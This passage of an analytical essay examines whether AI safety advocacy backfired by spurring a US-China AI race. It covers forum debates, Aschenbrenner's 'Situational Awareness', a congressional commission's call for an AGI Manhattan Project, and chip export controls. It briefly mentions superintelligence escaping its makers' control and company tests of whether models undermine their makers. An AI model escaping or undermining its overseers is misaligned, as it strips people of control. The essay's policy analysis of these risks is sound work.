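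In 2026, people inside the AI companies tried a message that is harder to misread. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported in July on a letter in which employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others asked the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary. By early December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had called for strict limits, all on the same day, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). These appeals named a remedy, which the one-sentence statement of May 2023 had left to officials. An official may still conclude that the companies have something too valuable to leave in private hands.

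### Replies from the community

Landau-Taylor's essay started a long argument on LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, in a thread also called *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*. The member who posted it there strongly disagreed with many parts but could not easily recall a better critique from an outsider. Others thought it very poor, partly because it treats a collection of quarrelling groups as a single movement. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter agreed that the movement had achieved the opposite of its goals by sparking an arms race, and partly blamed incompetent leadership. The commenter still thought that slowing AI down had merit.

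Several of the replies hit a real weakness, though not always the one that matters most for the question of backfire.

#### Most policy groups did not want a pause

One commenter objected that Landau-Taylor had misdescribed the policy organisations. The commenter said they wanted more openness from companies, more safety research, groundwork for international agreements and slower progress in China, and that hardly any were working for a pause or saw regulation mainly as a way to slow AI down.

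This corrects part of Landau-Taylor's first premise, about what the community has been telling officials and why. The correction fairly described many think tanks in early 2025, though the appeals of 2026 have made it less accurate. But it does little to defend them against the charge that their work backfired. Officials can learn that AI may be the most important technology in the world from a request for transparency just as well as from a request for a pause. And a group that tries to slow Chinese AI has already partly accepted the view of AI as a competition between countries.

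#### Time helps research as well as governments

Landau-Taylor thinks delay is useless because American government is in decline. He believes an Eisenhower administration would have handled AI better than Obama's, and Obama's better than Biden's. He argues that campaigners cannot know whether a delay would put AGI in more or less competent hands, because nobody can predict when AGI will arrive or when institutions will recover.

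The leading reply in the LessWrong thread was that most people who want to buy time want it for technical research on alignment. Unlike the quality of government, such research tends to accumulate, so its results would survive a decade of worse politicians. The commenter on the EA Forum added that if AI is dangerous, it will probably cause smaller harms before fatal ones, and slower development would give people more time to learn from them.

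This is the most successful of the replies. It gives a reason to value delay that does not depend on better politicians, and Landau-Taylor's fourth premise fails without an answer to it. It doesn't prove that delay would be enough, and the commenter who defended buying time was pessimistic that researchers could solve the open problems even in a hundred years. It also doesn't answer the rest of the argument, because if officials respond to the campaign by building faster, researchers get less time.

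#### Soldiers may be more careful than founders

Another commenter disagreed most with the essay's forecast that the government would drive AI research for military purposes. This was the belief the commenter most wished the community had not held ten years earlier, because without it people might have tried something else, with better results. The commenter thought clever technologists were more likely than military people to welcome the idea of AI replacing humans. Asked why the military would not invest more in AGI once it was convinced of AI's power, the commenter replied that military people were more used to thinking about adversaries and security, and had no culture of moving fast and breaking things. The commenter did not think it was obvious whether the military would hold back.

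The reply is an objection to Landau-Taylor's second premise. It is right that the history of other technologies cannot settle what the military would do with one that its own makers might fail to control. But a military used to thinking about adversaries can also decide to build for fear that the other side will get there first, as the cadets and staff whom Chalmers met at West Point expected. Evidence from 2026 also counts against the reply. In the dispute over Claude, the company was more cautious than the Pentagon, and Hegseth's memorandum, in which he expressed contempt for "Utopian Idealism", reads like the work of an impatient department. A different secretary might behave differently, so the reply may hold for some militaries at some times, but advocates cannot choose who will be in charge when their warning takes effect.

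#### State money could favour safety

A more optimistic commenter argued that the government could speed up alignment research more than it could speed up AI itself. The commenter estimated annual spending at about $0.1 billion on safety and about $200 billion on capabilities. On this view, the government could multiply safety spending many times over, but not capabilities spending, which the commenter thought already rivalled the US military budget.

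On these figures, safety received about 0.05% of the total. If the government added $20 billion and nearly all of it went to capabilities, capabilities spending would grow by roughly 10%. Safety spending would need only $10 million of the new money to grow at the same rate, and with any more than that it would grow faster. If safety received half the new money, its spending would rise about a hundredfold, to $10.1 billion, while capabilities spending would rise by only 5%.

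The reply shows that state funding does not automatically lead to harm, but measuring growth in percentage terms flatters the benefit. If safety received $20 million of the $20 billion, it would grow twice as fast as capabilities, but capabilities would still receive 999 times as much of the new money. Researchers need to learn to control powerful systems before somebody builds them, and the money for capabilities might speed up the building by more than the money for safety helps. No one knows quite what extra money would achieve, either. *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, a related appeal that compares military spending with spending on AI risk, assumes that 10% more money reduces the risk by at least 5%, but no one can be confident of that effect, especially after a hundredfold increase.

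The commenter's argument also depended on the government starting to care much more about both safety and capabilities. The selection mechanism is a reason to doubt that it would. A government that accepted that AI is powerful but ignored the claim that it is dangerous would have no reason to give safety even its small share.

#### Silence has costs too

The community had already tried saying less to governments, and AI companies raced anyway. One commenter recalled that the community mostly stayed away from governments until 2022 or 2023, mainly because it worried about military uses. Another had avoided posting about AI and talked to people privately instead, which they said might not have accomplished much but at least hadn't helped to start OpenAI.

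Landau-Taylor argues that officials might misuse a warning about AI, but he does not show that they would do better without one. They would still hear about AI from companies, generals and one another. Whether they would do better depends largely on whether states were already committed to AI. He suggests making institutions more competent in general, which would be worth doing but would take years and leave those other sources unopposed in the meantime. This objection shows that the case for silence is incomplete, but it does not show that speaking up did more good than harm.

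### Safety language and military standards

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, two critics outside the AI safety community, think its warnings do harm in a different way. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, and worry less about how fast the military adopts AI than about how carefully it does so. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (April 2025), they argued that AI companies and safety organisations were using talk of an arms race and of existential risk to replace strict engineering standards with vague ones. They call this "safety revisionism".

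The argument starts from the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on civilian nuclear power. Starr held that engineers should estimate how often a system will fail and how many people it will hurt, and that society, through its representatives, should decide how much risk to accept. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk that people accept in ordinary life. He worked during a nuclear arms race but did not think it justified letting engineers set the limit themselves.

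Safety engineers turn such limits into numerical targets. On a common scale, a protective system at the highest level may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and one at the lowest level at most once in ten. The engineers then write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system meets its target for a particular use and place.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have borrowed terms such as "safety case" without keeping their original meaning. Companies test a model's general capabilities, or try to show that it will not undermine its makers or cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without saying what probability of catastrophe would be acceptable. A commander cannot learn from such tests how often the model will misidentify a target. They fear that military officials will see the familiar terms and approve a system that has only "a veneer of safety".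 They point to Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to evaluate generative AI. The task force looked at capabilities instead of following established safety practice, and the Pentagon followed it with a cell for rapid experimentation.

They also offer an explanation for Vance's remark that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". Because the AI safety community had tied the word "safety" to speculative scenarios, a politician could dismiss safety while calling for reliable power plants, which depend on it.

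The complaint about missing numbers is sound even if one doesn't share the authors' doubts about existential risk, because a model can be both a long-term danger and too unreliable to pick targets. Some of their other claims have aged badly. They insist that AI is a support tool and not itself a weapon, but by June 2026 the NSA was reportedly using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

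The paper's account of who is responsible is less convincing. It treats companies that want to sell to the military and organisations that fear extinction as almost the same group, though they often want opposite things. It also fits poorly with Anthropic's resistance to the Pentagon, which relied on an argument about reliability much like the paper's own. Loose definitions may have made it easier for officials to buy AI without proper tests, but comparing definitions cannot show that officials would otherwise have applied the old standards.

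### Secrecy and concentration

Matthew Petti made a libertarian version of the argument in *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is Making AI Less Safe* (Reason, September 2026). He argues that fear of superintelligence leads would-be regulators, including the heads of AI companies, to keep the technology in the hands of an unaccountable monopoly. In his view, a ban on uncontrolled research would leave the public unable to understand what AI can do or to defend itself against people who misuse it.

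Petti finds the plan in *AI 2027*, a pair of scenarios by several well-known figures in AI safety. In the darker one, AI replaces humanity. In the happier one, the US government puts all the American AI laboratories under presidential control, forces China to accept international control of advanced computers, and creates a world government run by a benevolent AI. Petti thinks even this ending sounds dystopian. He is right that it reaches safety through an extraordinary concentration of power, though describing a scenario is not the same as recommending it.

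The events of June 2026 support much of Petti's description. The NSA's new role and the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 left officials and a few companies knowing more about advanced AI than the public did. But Petti attributes too much of this effect to one cause. The government acted mainly because models had become good at hacking, which worries even people who have never thought about superintelligence.

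He also finds it telling that the most dramatic warnings come from inside the companies. Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, had just publicly put the chance that AI causes human extinction in the next decade at 10%. Many critics think the companies issue such warnings because they want rules that only they can meet. Alexander (2026) replied in October, in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, that many of the executives had issued the same warnings before they had companies to protect, and that researchers without such an interest are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent.

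Alexander gives strong evidence that the fear is sincere, but it does not answer Petti's main point. Petti himself attributes the fear to an almost religious belief, and sincere believers can concentrate power as effectively as cynics. They may even have fewer doubts about doing so if they think the alternative is extinction.

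## Did "Situational Awareness" lead to the call for an AI Manhattan Project?

People who think the AI safety community's warnings backfired often point to two events in 2024. In June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay predicting that the US government would take charge of building AGI. In November, a congressional commission urged lawmakers to fund a Manhattan Project for AGI. The essay may have contributed to the recommendation, but nobody has produced direct evidence that it did, and the commissioners had their own reasons for wanting to beat China.

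### What Aschenbrenner predicted and urged

Aschenbrenner built his early career in the AI safety community. He worked at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre close to EA, and helped run the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in 2022. He then joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of the essay, he has said publicly that OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. He went on to run an investment firm that bets on AGI.

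He reached his forecast by extending trends. He estimated that the computing power behind leading models was growing roughly threefold a year and that better algorithms contributed a similar gain. Multiplied together, these gave about a tenfold gain each year, or ten-thousandfold over four years. In the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, he wrote, OpenAI's models had gone from the level of a preschooler to that of a bright high-school student. He expected another jump of that size, which he thought made AGI by 2027 plausible. He argued that many copies of such an AI could then do AI research, fit a decade of progress into a year or less, and produce superintelligence before the end of the decade.

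Much of Leopold Aschenbrenner's practical advice in "Situational Awareness" concerned spying. He thought China could easily steal the leading laboratories' secrets, and he wanted them guarded as closely as the plans for a B-21 bomber. He also wanted the United States and its allies to keep a clear lead, partly for safety, because a country a year or two ahead could spend some of that time on alignment. He called an international treaty "fanciful" because a country that signed it could easily break out of it.

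In its most quoted passage, "Situational Awareness" predicted that the mood in Washington would turn sombre around 2026 or 2027 and officials would start asking, "do we need an AGI Manhattan Project?" The project would be under way by 2028 at the latest, with a core team of a few hundred researchers at a secure site. The forecasting question *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?* is based on this prediction.

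Aschenbrenner mainly predicted that the project would happen, but he also argued that it was the only safe way to build superintelligence, so a reader could easily take the forecast as a recommendation. The reviewer of his essay points out that he called himself a great believer in the American private sector and three pages later, in the reviewer's words, called for the largest peacetime nationalisation in the country's history.

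### What the commission recommended

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000, advises lawmakers on how trade with China affects national security but cannot make policy. The first of the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*, dated 19 November 2024, was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" that would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability".

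The commissioners proposed that Congress authorize and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also proposed that the secretary of defense give AI-related goods a "DX rating", the highest priority in the government's system for obtaining supplies. Manufacturers must fill DX-rated orders before lower-priority ones. The recommendation does not specify a sum or mention safety, alignment or how anyone would control the result.

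The recommended project is also less like the original Manhattan Project than its name suggests. The government would pay companies to do the work and remove obstacles for them, whereas Aschenbrenner expected the state to absorb them. His two main safety worries, that spies would steal the technology and that its makers would lose control of it, do not appear in the recommendation.

The commission's own evidence gave little reason to hurry. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter that carries the recommendation, found that the United States led in AI models and total computing power, and that it and like-minded countries had the advantage in advanced chips. The chapter also described large Chinese investments in AI, including for the military, but a country can spend heavily on AI without trying to build AGI. A journalist who went through the almost 800-page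 report found that it mentioned AGI only in the passages recommending that the United States race to build it. He also found basic errors, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed.

One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, still told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". He argued that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power (Martina and Tong, 2024, *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*). Helberg also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the military.

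### Grief and blame on the EA Forum

On the day the commission released its report, Larks, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, posted the Reuters story there under its headline, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024). Another member, sapphire, replied the next morning, after a day spent crying, "we contributed to this". Sapphire wrote that many important people had read Aschenbrenner's essay and that the groundwork was older than the essay. A third member, Sharmake, compared the report to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States, although it had far fewer.

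About two hours after Larks posted, Ben West, who had helped to moderate the forum, wrote the comment that people remember best, in his thread *Ben_West's Quick takes*. West said he used to find it a bit silly and self-important to avoid discussing AI's power for fear of an arms race, because he assumed defence leaders would not listen to "some random internet charity nerds" and change policy as a result. He now wrote, "Well, they are and they are." West named only the essay, but some of those who replied were plainly thinking of the commission too.

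In one reply, Yanni Kyriacos, an AI safety campaigner, reported meeting Australia's assistant defence minister after sending a single email, which suggests that West was right about access. But getting a meeting is much easier than changing a policy, and West offered no evidence of a policy change.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thought that one act by Aschenbrenner might have done enough harm to make EA's total effect on the world negative. He wrote that EA is very good at finding places where a small push has large effects, but that it has no good method for deciding which way to push and no reliable way of getting people of good character into those places.

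Much of the argument that followed was about whether Aschenbrenner counted as an effective altruist. A member called JWS listed points on both sides. Aschenbrenner thought AGI was near and alignment vital, had worked for EA institutions, and almost certainly knew many people in the movement. But he did not seem to have called himself an effective altruist recently, and many effective altruists had disputed his essay. When others wrote of what "we" had done, JWS asked "who the heck is we/us?" David Mathers thought that someone who had helped run the Future Fund was clearly an effective altruist, or had only just stopped being one, but he did not think this made the rest of the movement responsible for everything Aschenbrenner did.

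In Larks's thread, akash asked whether "we" had made Aschenbrenner write his chapter on prevailing over China. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered that Aschenbrenner probably would not have written the essay without the community and Holden Karnofsky's mentorship. Akash accepted this but did not think the whole community was to blame, comparing it to the physicists of the 1930s, most of whom had not intended to make the atomic bomb possible.

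Habryka and Mathers can both be right, because one was talking about causes and the other about blame. Causes matter more to the question of backfire. A funder deciding whether to train and promote ambitious young people should consider what they go on to do, even after they leave the movement. It should also count the good that former members do, which Kulveit's pessimistic tally left out.

Michael Dickens rejected the premise that the commission had listened to the community. He argued that if it had heard the community's central view, it would have worried about misalignment and opposed an arms race. Habryka replied that he had heard that many of the community's own policy staff were hawkish on China. West then suggested, as a compromise, that people might take the catchiest of EA's ideas and filter them through what they already believe, as critics of the pause campaign had feared. On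 this view, the result would look little like what most effective altruists want, but it would still differ from what would have happened without them.

### The community's case against the project

Dickens was right that a Manhattan Project was far from what many in the community wanted. Over the following months, several of them published arguments against one, though they disagreed about whether superintelligence would give its owner power over everyone else.

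In *The Manhattan Trap*, published around the turn of 2025, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to. If superintelligence would give its owner decisive military power, a rival that sees the United States getting close has a strong reason to attack first. If it is powerful enough to defeat a rival state, it may also be powerful enough to escape its makers' control, and racing leaves them less time to make it safe. Even if neither happens, a few officials would end up with enough power to threaten democracy at home.

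They concluded that the two countries face a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose each country gets 4 if both hold back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing alone is the best outcome, worth perhaps 5. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 4*p* + 1, so racing is always better. In a trust dilemma, racing alone is worth less than holding back together, say 3, because the winner may lose control of what it has built. Racing is then worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1, and holding back is better whenever *p* is more than one half. Each country therefore has good reason to hold back if it can be fairly sure that the other will, and a way of checking on each other becomes more valuable than a head start.

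The case for racing therefore depends largely on how bad a Chinese victory would be. Dickens thought a race was a mistake even if there was only a 5% chance that alignment was hard. Habryka answered that some people consider a superintelligence loyal to the Chinese government about as bad as one loyal to nobody. For them, a 5% risk of losing control is acceptable if racing prevents a larger risk of a Chinese victory. Dickens found that view unreasonable because a China in control of AI would presumably still want people to exist and mostly live good lives. Dickens seems right that extinction would be worse, but this argument would not persuade someone who fears permanent dictatorship almost as much.

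*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, had more influential authors. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which issued the one-sentence statement of 2023. Eric Schmidt used to run Google and had chaired a national commission on AI that urged the United States to stay ahead of China. Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a supplier to the Pentagon. They thought that if the United States tried to build a superweapon, a rival would sabotage the project, first by spying and hacking and in the end perhaps by bombing data centres. A huge secret project would be hard to hide from satellites, so it would invite the attack that its backers hoped to make impossible.

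"Superintelligence Strategy" called the standoff created by threats of sabotage Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and wanted states to make it stable. It did not oppose competition itself, and it recommended more domestic chip-making, more military use of AI, and tight controls to keep dangerous systems from terrorists. Its argument could reach officials who would ignore a plea for restraint. However, software is much harder to count than missiles, and a threat of sabotage keeps the peace only if each side can tell how close the other is to superintelligence.

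In early 2025, a student of international relations made a different argument on the EA Forum, criticizing "AGI realism". This is Aschenbrenner's name for his own position, which holds that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that America must lead. The student doubted that technology wins wars as reliably as this position assumes. The United States withdrew from Afghanistan in 2021 despite having an economy nearly 1,200 times the size of Afghanistan's, because countries fight most wars for limited aims and with limited effort. A bid for dominance also tends to push other states into alliances against it. If there is no sharp line between very good AI and superintelligence, a temporary lead may not last long enough to use.

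The example of Afghanistan does not fully answer Aschenbrenner's argument, which was about a technology that would make victory easy. The student conceded that this was the obvious counterargument. James Fearon, a political scientist, addressed it more directly in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He argued that even AGI would not let a country destroy all of a well-prepared enemy's nuclear weapons in one strike, because no one could test such an attack beforehand and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random or keep its systems off any network. If Fearon is right, winning the race would bring less advantage than Aschenbrenner, Katzke and Futerman supposed, and there is less reason either to race or to attack whoever is ahead. But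 Karl Mueller pointed out in the same collection that a state might attack because it feared such a strike, even if the strike was impossible.

In the papers from a RAND initiative, Sarah Kreps made the best case for speed. She thought the most dangerous time would be a long period in which nobody knew how far anyone else had got, and that a faster, more open race could shorten it. Her argument gives little support to a new Manhattan Project, because the original was secret as well as fast. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, answered that competition was already making companies cut corners. Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures and Jaan Tallinn helped fund the initiative, so the AI safety community's money paid for arguments on both sides.

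Other critics objected more to the Manhattan Project as a model than to the goal. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) accepted that American leadership in AGI was vital but preferred to model the effort on the Apollo programme, which had drawn on the whole of society, rather than on a narrow weapons project. The AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* departed further from the commission's view. It prioritised building "situational awareness" in government and preparing to coordinate with adversaries. It suggested a congressional committee on AGI, a register of advanced chips, and equipment that would limit data centres to running AI models instead of training new ones. However, building situational awareness in government carries the same risk as Aschenbrenner's essay.

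### How much did the essay matter?

Mathers asked in West's thread for hard evidence that Aschenbrenner had influenced the commission, then searched the report and did not find his name. Mathers said this does not prove much. The commissioners cited no source for their AGI recommendation, so his name would be missing even if they had read him.

Dickens also looked through the list of witnesses for anyone close to EA and found only one organisation, CSET, with two testimonies. On a quick reading, the tone of both struck him as vaguely in favour of an arms race, but neither clearly called for one. His count was too low, because both CSET witnesses appeared alongside two from RAND and one from the Center for a New American Security at the commission's hearing of 1 February 2024, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*. So five of the hearing's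 nine witnesses worked for think tanks that the community's main funders had supported.

That is less damning than it sounds. The commission heard 59 witnesses during the year, and someone who works for a think tank need not share its funders' views. The hearing's three panels dealt with Chinese products in American networks, China's military use of AI and quantum technology, and its commercial progress. CSET's Ngor Luong, for instance, reviewed Chinese investment in AI and how China governs it. The witnesses may have strengthened the commissioners' interest in Chinese technology, but the panels' subjects don't suggest that any of them proposed a crash programme for AGI.

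The hearing is better evidence that the commissioners would have wanted a race without Aschenbrenner's influence. Helberg, one of its two chairs, said in his opening statement, four months before the essay appeared, that "technology dominance should be our north star". He reasoned that China has four times as many people as the United States, so if it became equally productive, its economy would be four times as large, and perhaps its military too. The United States would therefore lose if China merely matched its productivity. This argument does not depend on any belief about superintelligence.

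The commissioners' other recommendations support the same conclusion. They also wanted the government to support quantum technology and biotechnology at every stage from basic research to the market. The AI safety community had not spent years warning officials about quantum computers, so its warnings cannot explain the recommendation to support them.

But the commissioners asked for a Manhattan Project only for AGI, a term Helberg had not used in his February statement, though he called AI a "factory for intelligence" that could solve any puzzle. AGI moved to the top of the list between February and 11 October, when the commissioners finished updating the report. *Situational Awareness* appeared in that period and spread widely. Companies were also talking openly about building AGI, and the commission gained a new member, Michael Kuiken, who had advised the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck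 Schumer, on national security. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), people in Silicon Valley's AI scene had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before Aschenbrenner brought the idea into the mainstream. That makes him less important, but the AI safety community may still bear some responsibility, because its members were a large part of that scene.

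"Situational Awareness," directly or through the discussion it started, most likely gave people who already wanted to outspend China a name for their plan and some urgency. It may have made their recommendation bolder, but it is much less likely to be the reason they wanted a race.

The commissioners' later statements fit this account, because they were mostly about China. All 12 had voted for the whole report, and it is not public who drafted the recommendation, but Helberg, Kuiken and Randall Schriver became its main advocates. Kuiken told a hearing on the report that it was critical to be the first mover on AGI, according to The Washington Times (2024). He and Schriver were still promoting the plan in February 2025, in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). By May, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised Americans with a powerful model, Kuiken was saying of China's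 AI developers, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain", and that Americans should always assume so, according to The Washington Times (2025). An official who reasons like that will want to race whatever the evidence shows, and doesn't need an essay to persuade him.

The recommendation has had little visible effect. Congress has not created the programme, and Trump's Genesis Mission does not aim at AGI. Trump did give Helberg, one of the plan's advocates, a senior post at the State Department, but the influence he gained was over foreign economic policy. Mathers suspected that Trump's daughter Ivanka sharing the essay online had mattered more than the commission. That is a reasonable guess given how much weight Trump puts on personal loyalty, but there is no public sign of what he thought of the essay, or that he heard of it.

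Aschenbrenner's influence is harder to judge because he predicted that officials would turn to a Manhattan Project once they understood what AGI could do. If he was right, the commission might have made the same recommendation without him. Drafts, emails or a commissioner's recollections could show whether any commissioners had the essay in mind, just as leaked accounts of RAND's drafts linked RAND to Biden's executive order, but not what the commission would have written if he had not published it. Since he was writing for the public as an individual, even a proven link would reveal very little about the fellows and think-tank staff who advised officials in private.

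## Did support for chip export controls feed a race with China?

The AI safety community's influence is better documented for chip export controls than for any other policy it has backed. On 7 October 2022, the Biden administration all but banned sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Several of the officials who designed the policy came from CSET, a think tank launched with Open Philanthropy funding. The controls probably worsened the rivalry with China, but they also kept Chinese companies short of computing power, and the government would likely have adopted some version of them without the community's support.

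Companies train advanced models on thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan with machines from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. Few companies can do any of these jobs, so a government with power over one of them can cut off a whole country's supply. The "foreign direct product rule" also lets American officials restrict goods made abroad with American technology.

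### From think-tank papers to federal rules

CSET researchers recommended controls of this kind more than two years before Biden imposed them. In February 2020 Carrick Flynn, who had helped run an AI governance centre at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published a CSET brief supporting tighter controls on chip technology. Saif Khan wrote several CSET papers on how controls could slow Chinese AI. In September 2020 Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, urged the House Budget Committee to support controls on chip-making equipment, alongside allies. Khan told the Senate in March 2021 that controls would help democracies lead in advanced chips, though he also wanted the United States to look for ways to work with China and "avoid races to the bottom".

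The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created and Eric Schmidt chaired, came to a similar view. Matheny was a member. In its 2021 report, the commission recommended that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips.

Many of these people then joined the Biden administration. Matheny took a senior technology post in the White House. Khan went to the National Security Council (NSC), as did Tarun Chhabra, another CSET author, and Chris McGuire, the commission's head of research. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, describes Chhabra as a key architect of the controls. Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told the publication that CSET and the commission were the two most influential institutions outside government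 on the subject.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives much the same account, also based on interviews with officials. The NSC's technology staff had settled on its approach by the summer of 2021, but Treasury officials resisted. They expected China to catch up regardless, and preferred keeping it dependent on American technology to giving it a reason to build its own. The NSC staff could answer with research from CSET and the commission, which had found that China lacked the expertise to make the necessary machines. Biden sided with the NSC.

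His officials also went beyond the commission's advice. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that being "a couple of generations ahead" was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible". Part of the reason was that a country with enough money and power stations can make up for a two-generation lag. If each generation doubles a chip's speed, four chips from two generations back can together do roughly the work of one new chip, though they use more electricity.

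American hostility to Chinese chip-making predated all of this. Trump's first administration put the Chinese company Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019, used the foreign direct product rule against it in 2020, and pressed the Netherlands to withhold its best chip-making machines from China. McGuire told The Wire China that Trump's officials had "demonstrated we had the regulatory tools". The Pentagon worried that China's military was catching up, and both parties in Congress cheered the controls once they were in place.

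Different advisers would probably have restricted Chinese chip-making too, but they might still have allowed AI chip sales to China, or lost the argument with the Treasury. The 2022 rules were unusually broad, partly because of people who had worked out the details before they took office.

### Were the community's policy staff hawks?

The jobs these people held are on record, but their motives are harder to establish. Matheny and Flynn had both worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied existential risk. Chhabra described the controls to an interviewer as "pushing back in the tech war" that China had waged for decades, which sounds more like a China strategist than someone afraid of misalignment. He later became Anthropic's head of national security policy, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. His move shows how closely the AI safety and China strategy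 communities have mixed, but it is weak evidence of what he believed in 2022.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* attributes the controls partly to a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy, which now has a new name, so the criticism comes from a publication with ties to the AI safety community. The Carnegie interviews partly support this claim. The NSC staff assumed that AI's abilities would rise steeply with computing power, so small early restrictions would have large effects later. But the published rules cite nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and surveillance, which gave officials enough reason to act even if they had never thought about AGI.

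The rest of the evidence is mostly rumour. In November 2024, Oliver Habryka wrote on the EA Forum that he had heard that much of the policy staff close to Open Philanthropy had been hawkish for years, and that some of their leaders had broadly agreed with what Aschenbrenner wrote about China. He thought there was about a 50% chance that this was true, and asked Muehlhauser, Karnofsky and Matheny to state their positions. He was about 80% confident that Dario Amodei had long been a hawk and that Anthropic had often justified building more capable models by the need to beat China.

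Another member remembered CSET as known for opposing escalation. Under Matheny, this member said, it had debunked inflated claims about Chinese AI because its staff thought false fears in Washington made an arms race more likely. Someone else praised Helen Toner, one of CSET's first staff, for writing against hawkishness, but said that at a recent AI security conference in Las Vegas they had heard very hawkish opinions from people worried about extinction. A third person recalled that "we need to beat China" had been the mainstream position in the community until around the release of ChatGPT.

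These recollections conflict less than they seem to. CSET's staff could tell officials that China was behind and also advise them on how to keep it there. Habryka attributed the hawkishness to social pressure. He argued that people in Washington are heavily penalized for saying that AI will be immensely powerful while seeing no urgency in beating China, so those who moved there gradually adopted the local view. If he is right, the community's contact with government changed its own members at least as much as it changed officials.

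### The charge that controls declare hostility

Karthik Tadepalli argued against the controls in Larks's thread about the proposed Manhattan Project. He called them "a declaration of hostility" and thought they were enough on their own to start an arms race. He argued that they force the American and Chinese economies apart, which leaves each country with less to lose from a race and more to gain. He also found them hard to justify unless one believed a race had begun or soon would. He concluded that the AI policy people who backed the controls found an arms race acceptable.

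Habryka thought this was too strong, but he had believed from the start that the controls would probably make a race worse. When members of the community celebrated the controls as a great success, he became more inclined to think that the community's future policy work would do net harm, though the collapse of FTX influenced him more.

Some members of the AI safety community saw this danger at once. A week after the rules came out, Stephen Clare, writing as poppinfresh (2022), posted an early assessment on the EA Forum titled *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China*. One reader replied that the rules showed China that the United States considered itself in an AI arms race, and that they seemed a great way to make China invest even more in AI.

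Buying its best chips from Taiwan would give China a reason not to invade, because an invasion would cut off the supply. A ban on those sales removes that reason. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a further danger, that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan if they believed that American companies were close to AGI and relied on Taiwanese chips.

The same essay criticises how the purpose of the controls changed. They grew out of "compute governance", the idea that governments can control AI by controlling the hardware it needs. Its early supporters wanted to stop anyone, including terrorists, from misusing advanced AI. By 2022 the policy was aimed almost entirely at China. That change matters to the question of backfire because limiting only one rival is a competitive move, unlike a treaty that limits both.

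Tadepalli's inference about motives is less convincing than his point about hostility. Someone can dread a race, think it likely anyway, and want the more careful side to have a long lead so that it can slow down without falling behind. But the leading side has to choose to slow down, and supporters of the controls had no way to make it do so.

### Leverage and trust

One defence of the controls is that they slow China without speeding up the United States, and some supporters in the community apparently liked them for that reason. If American companies are ahead, slowing China does not bring the first dangerous system any closer. This is mostly right, but it leaves out the chip shortage. When Nvidia cannot meet demand, chips that it is barred from selling to China can go to American data centres instead, which gives American companies a little more computing power than they would have had.

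CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* defends the controls on another ground, arguing that Chinese leaders had decided before October 2022 to do whatever it took to end their dependence on American technology, and that nobody had a realistic chance of talking them out of it. If so, the controls did less damage to goodwill than critics suppose. They could still have made China's effort more urgent, and they certainly gave Huawei customers who would have preferred Nvidia.

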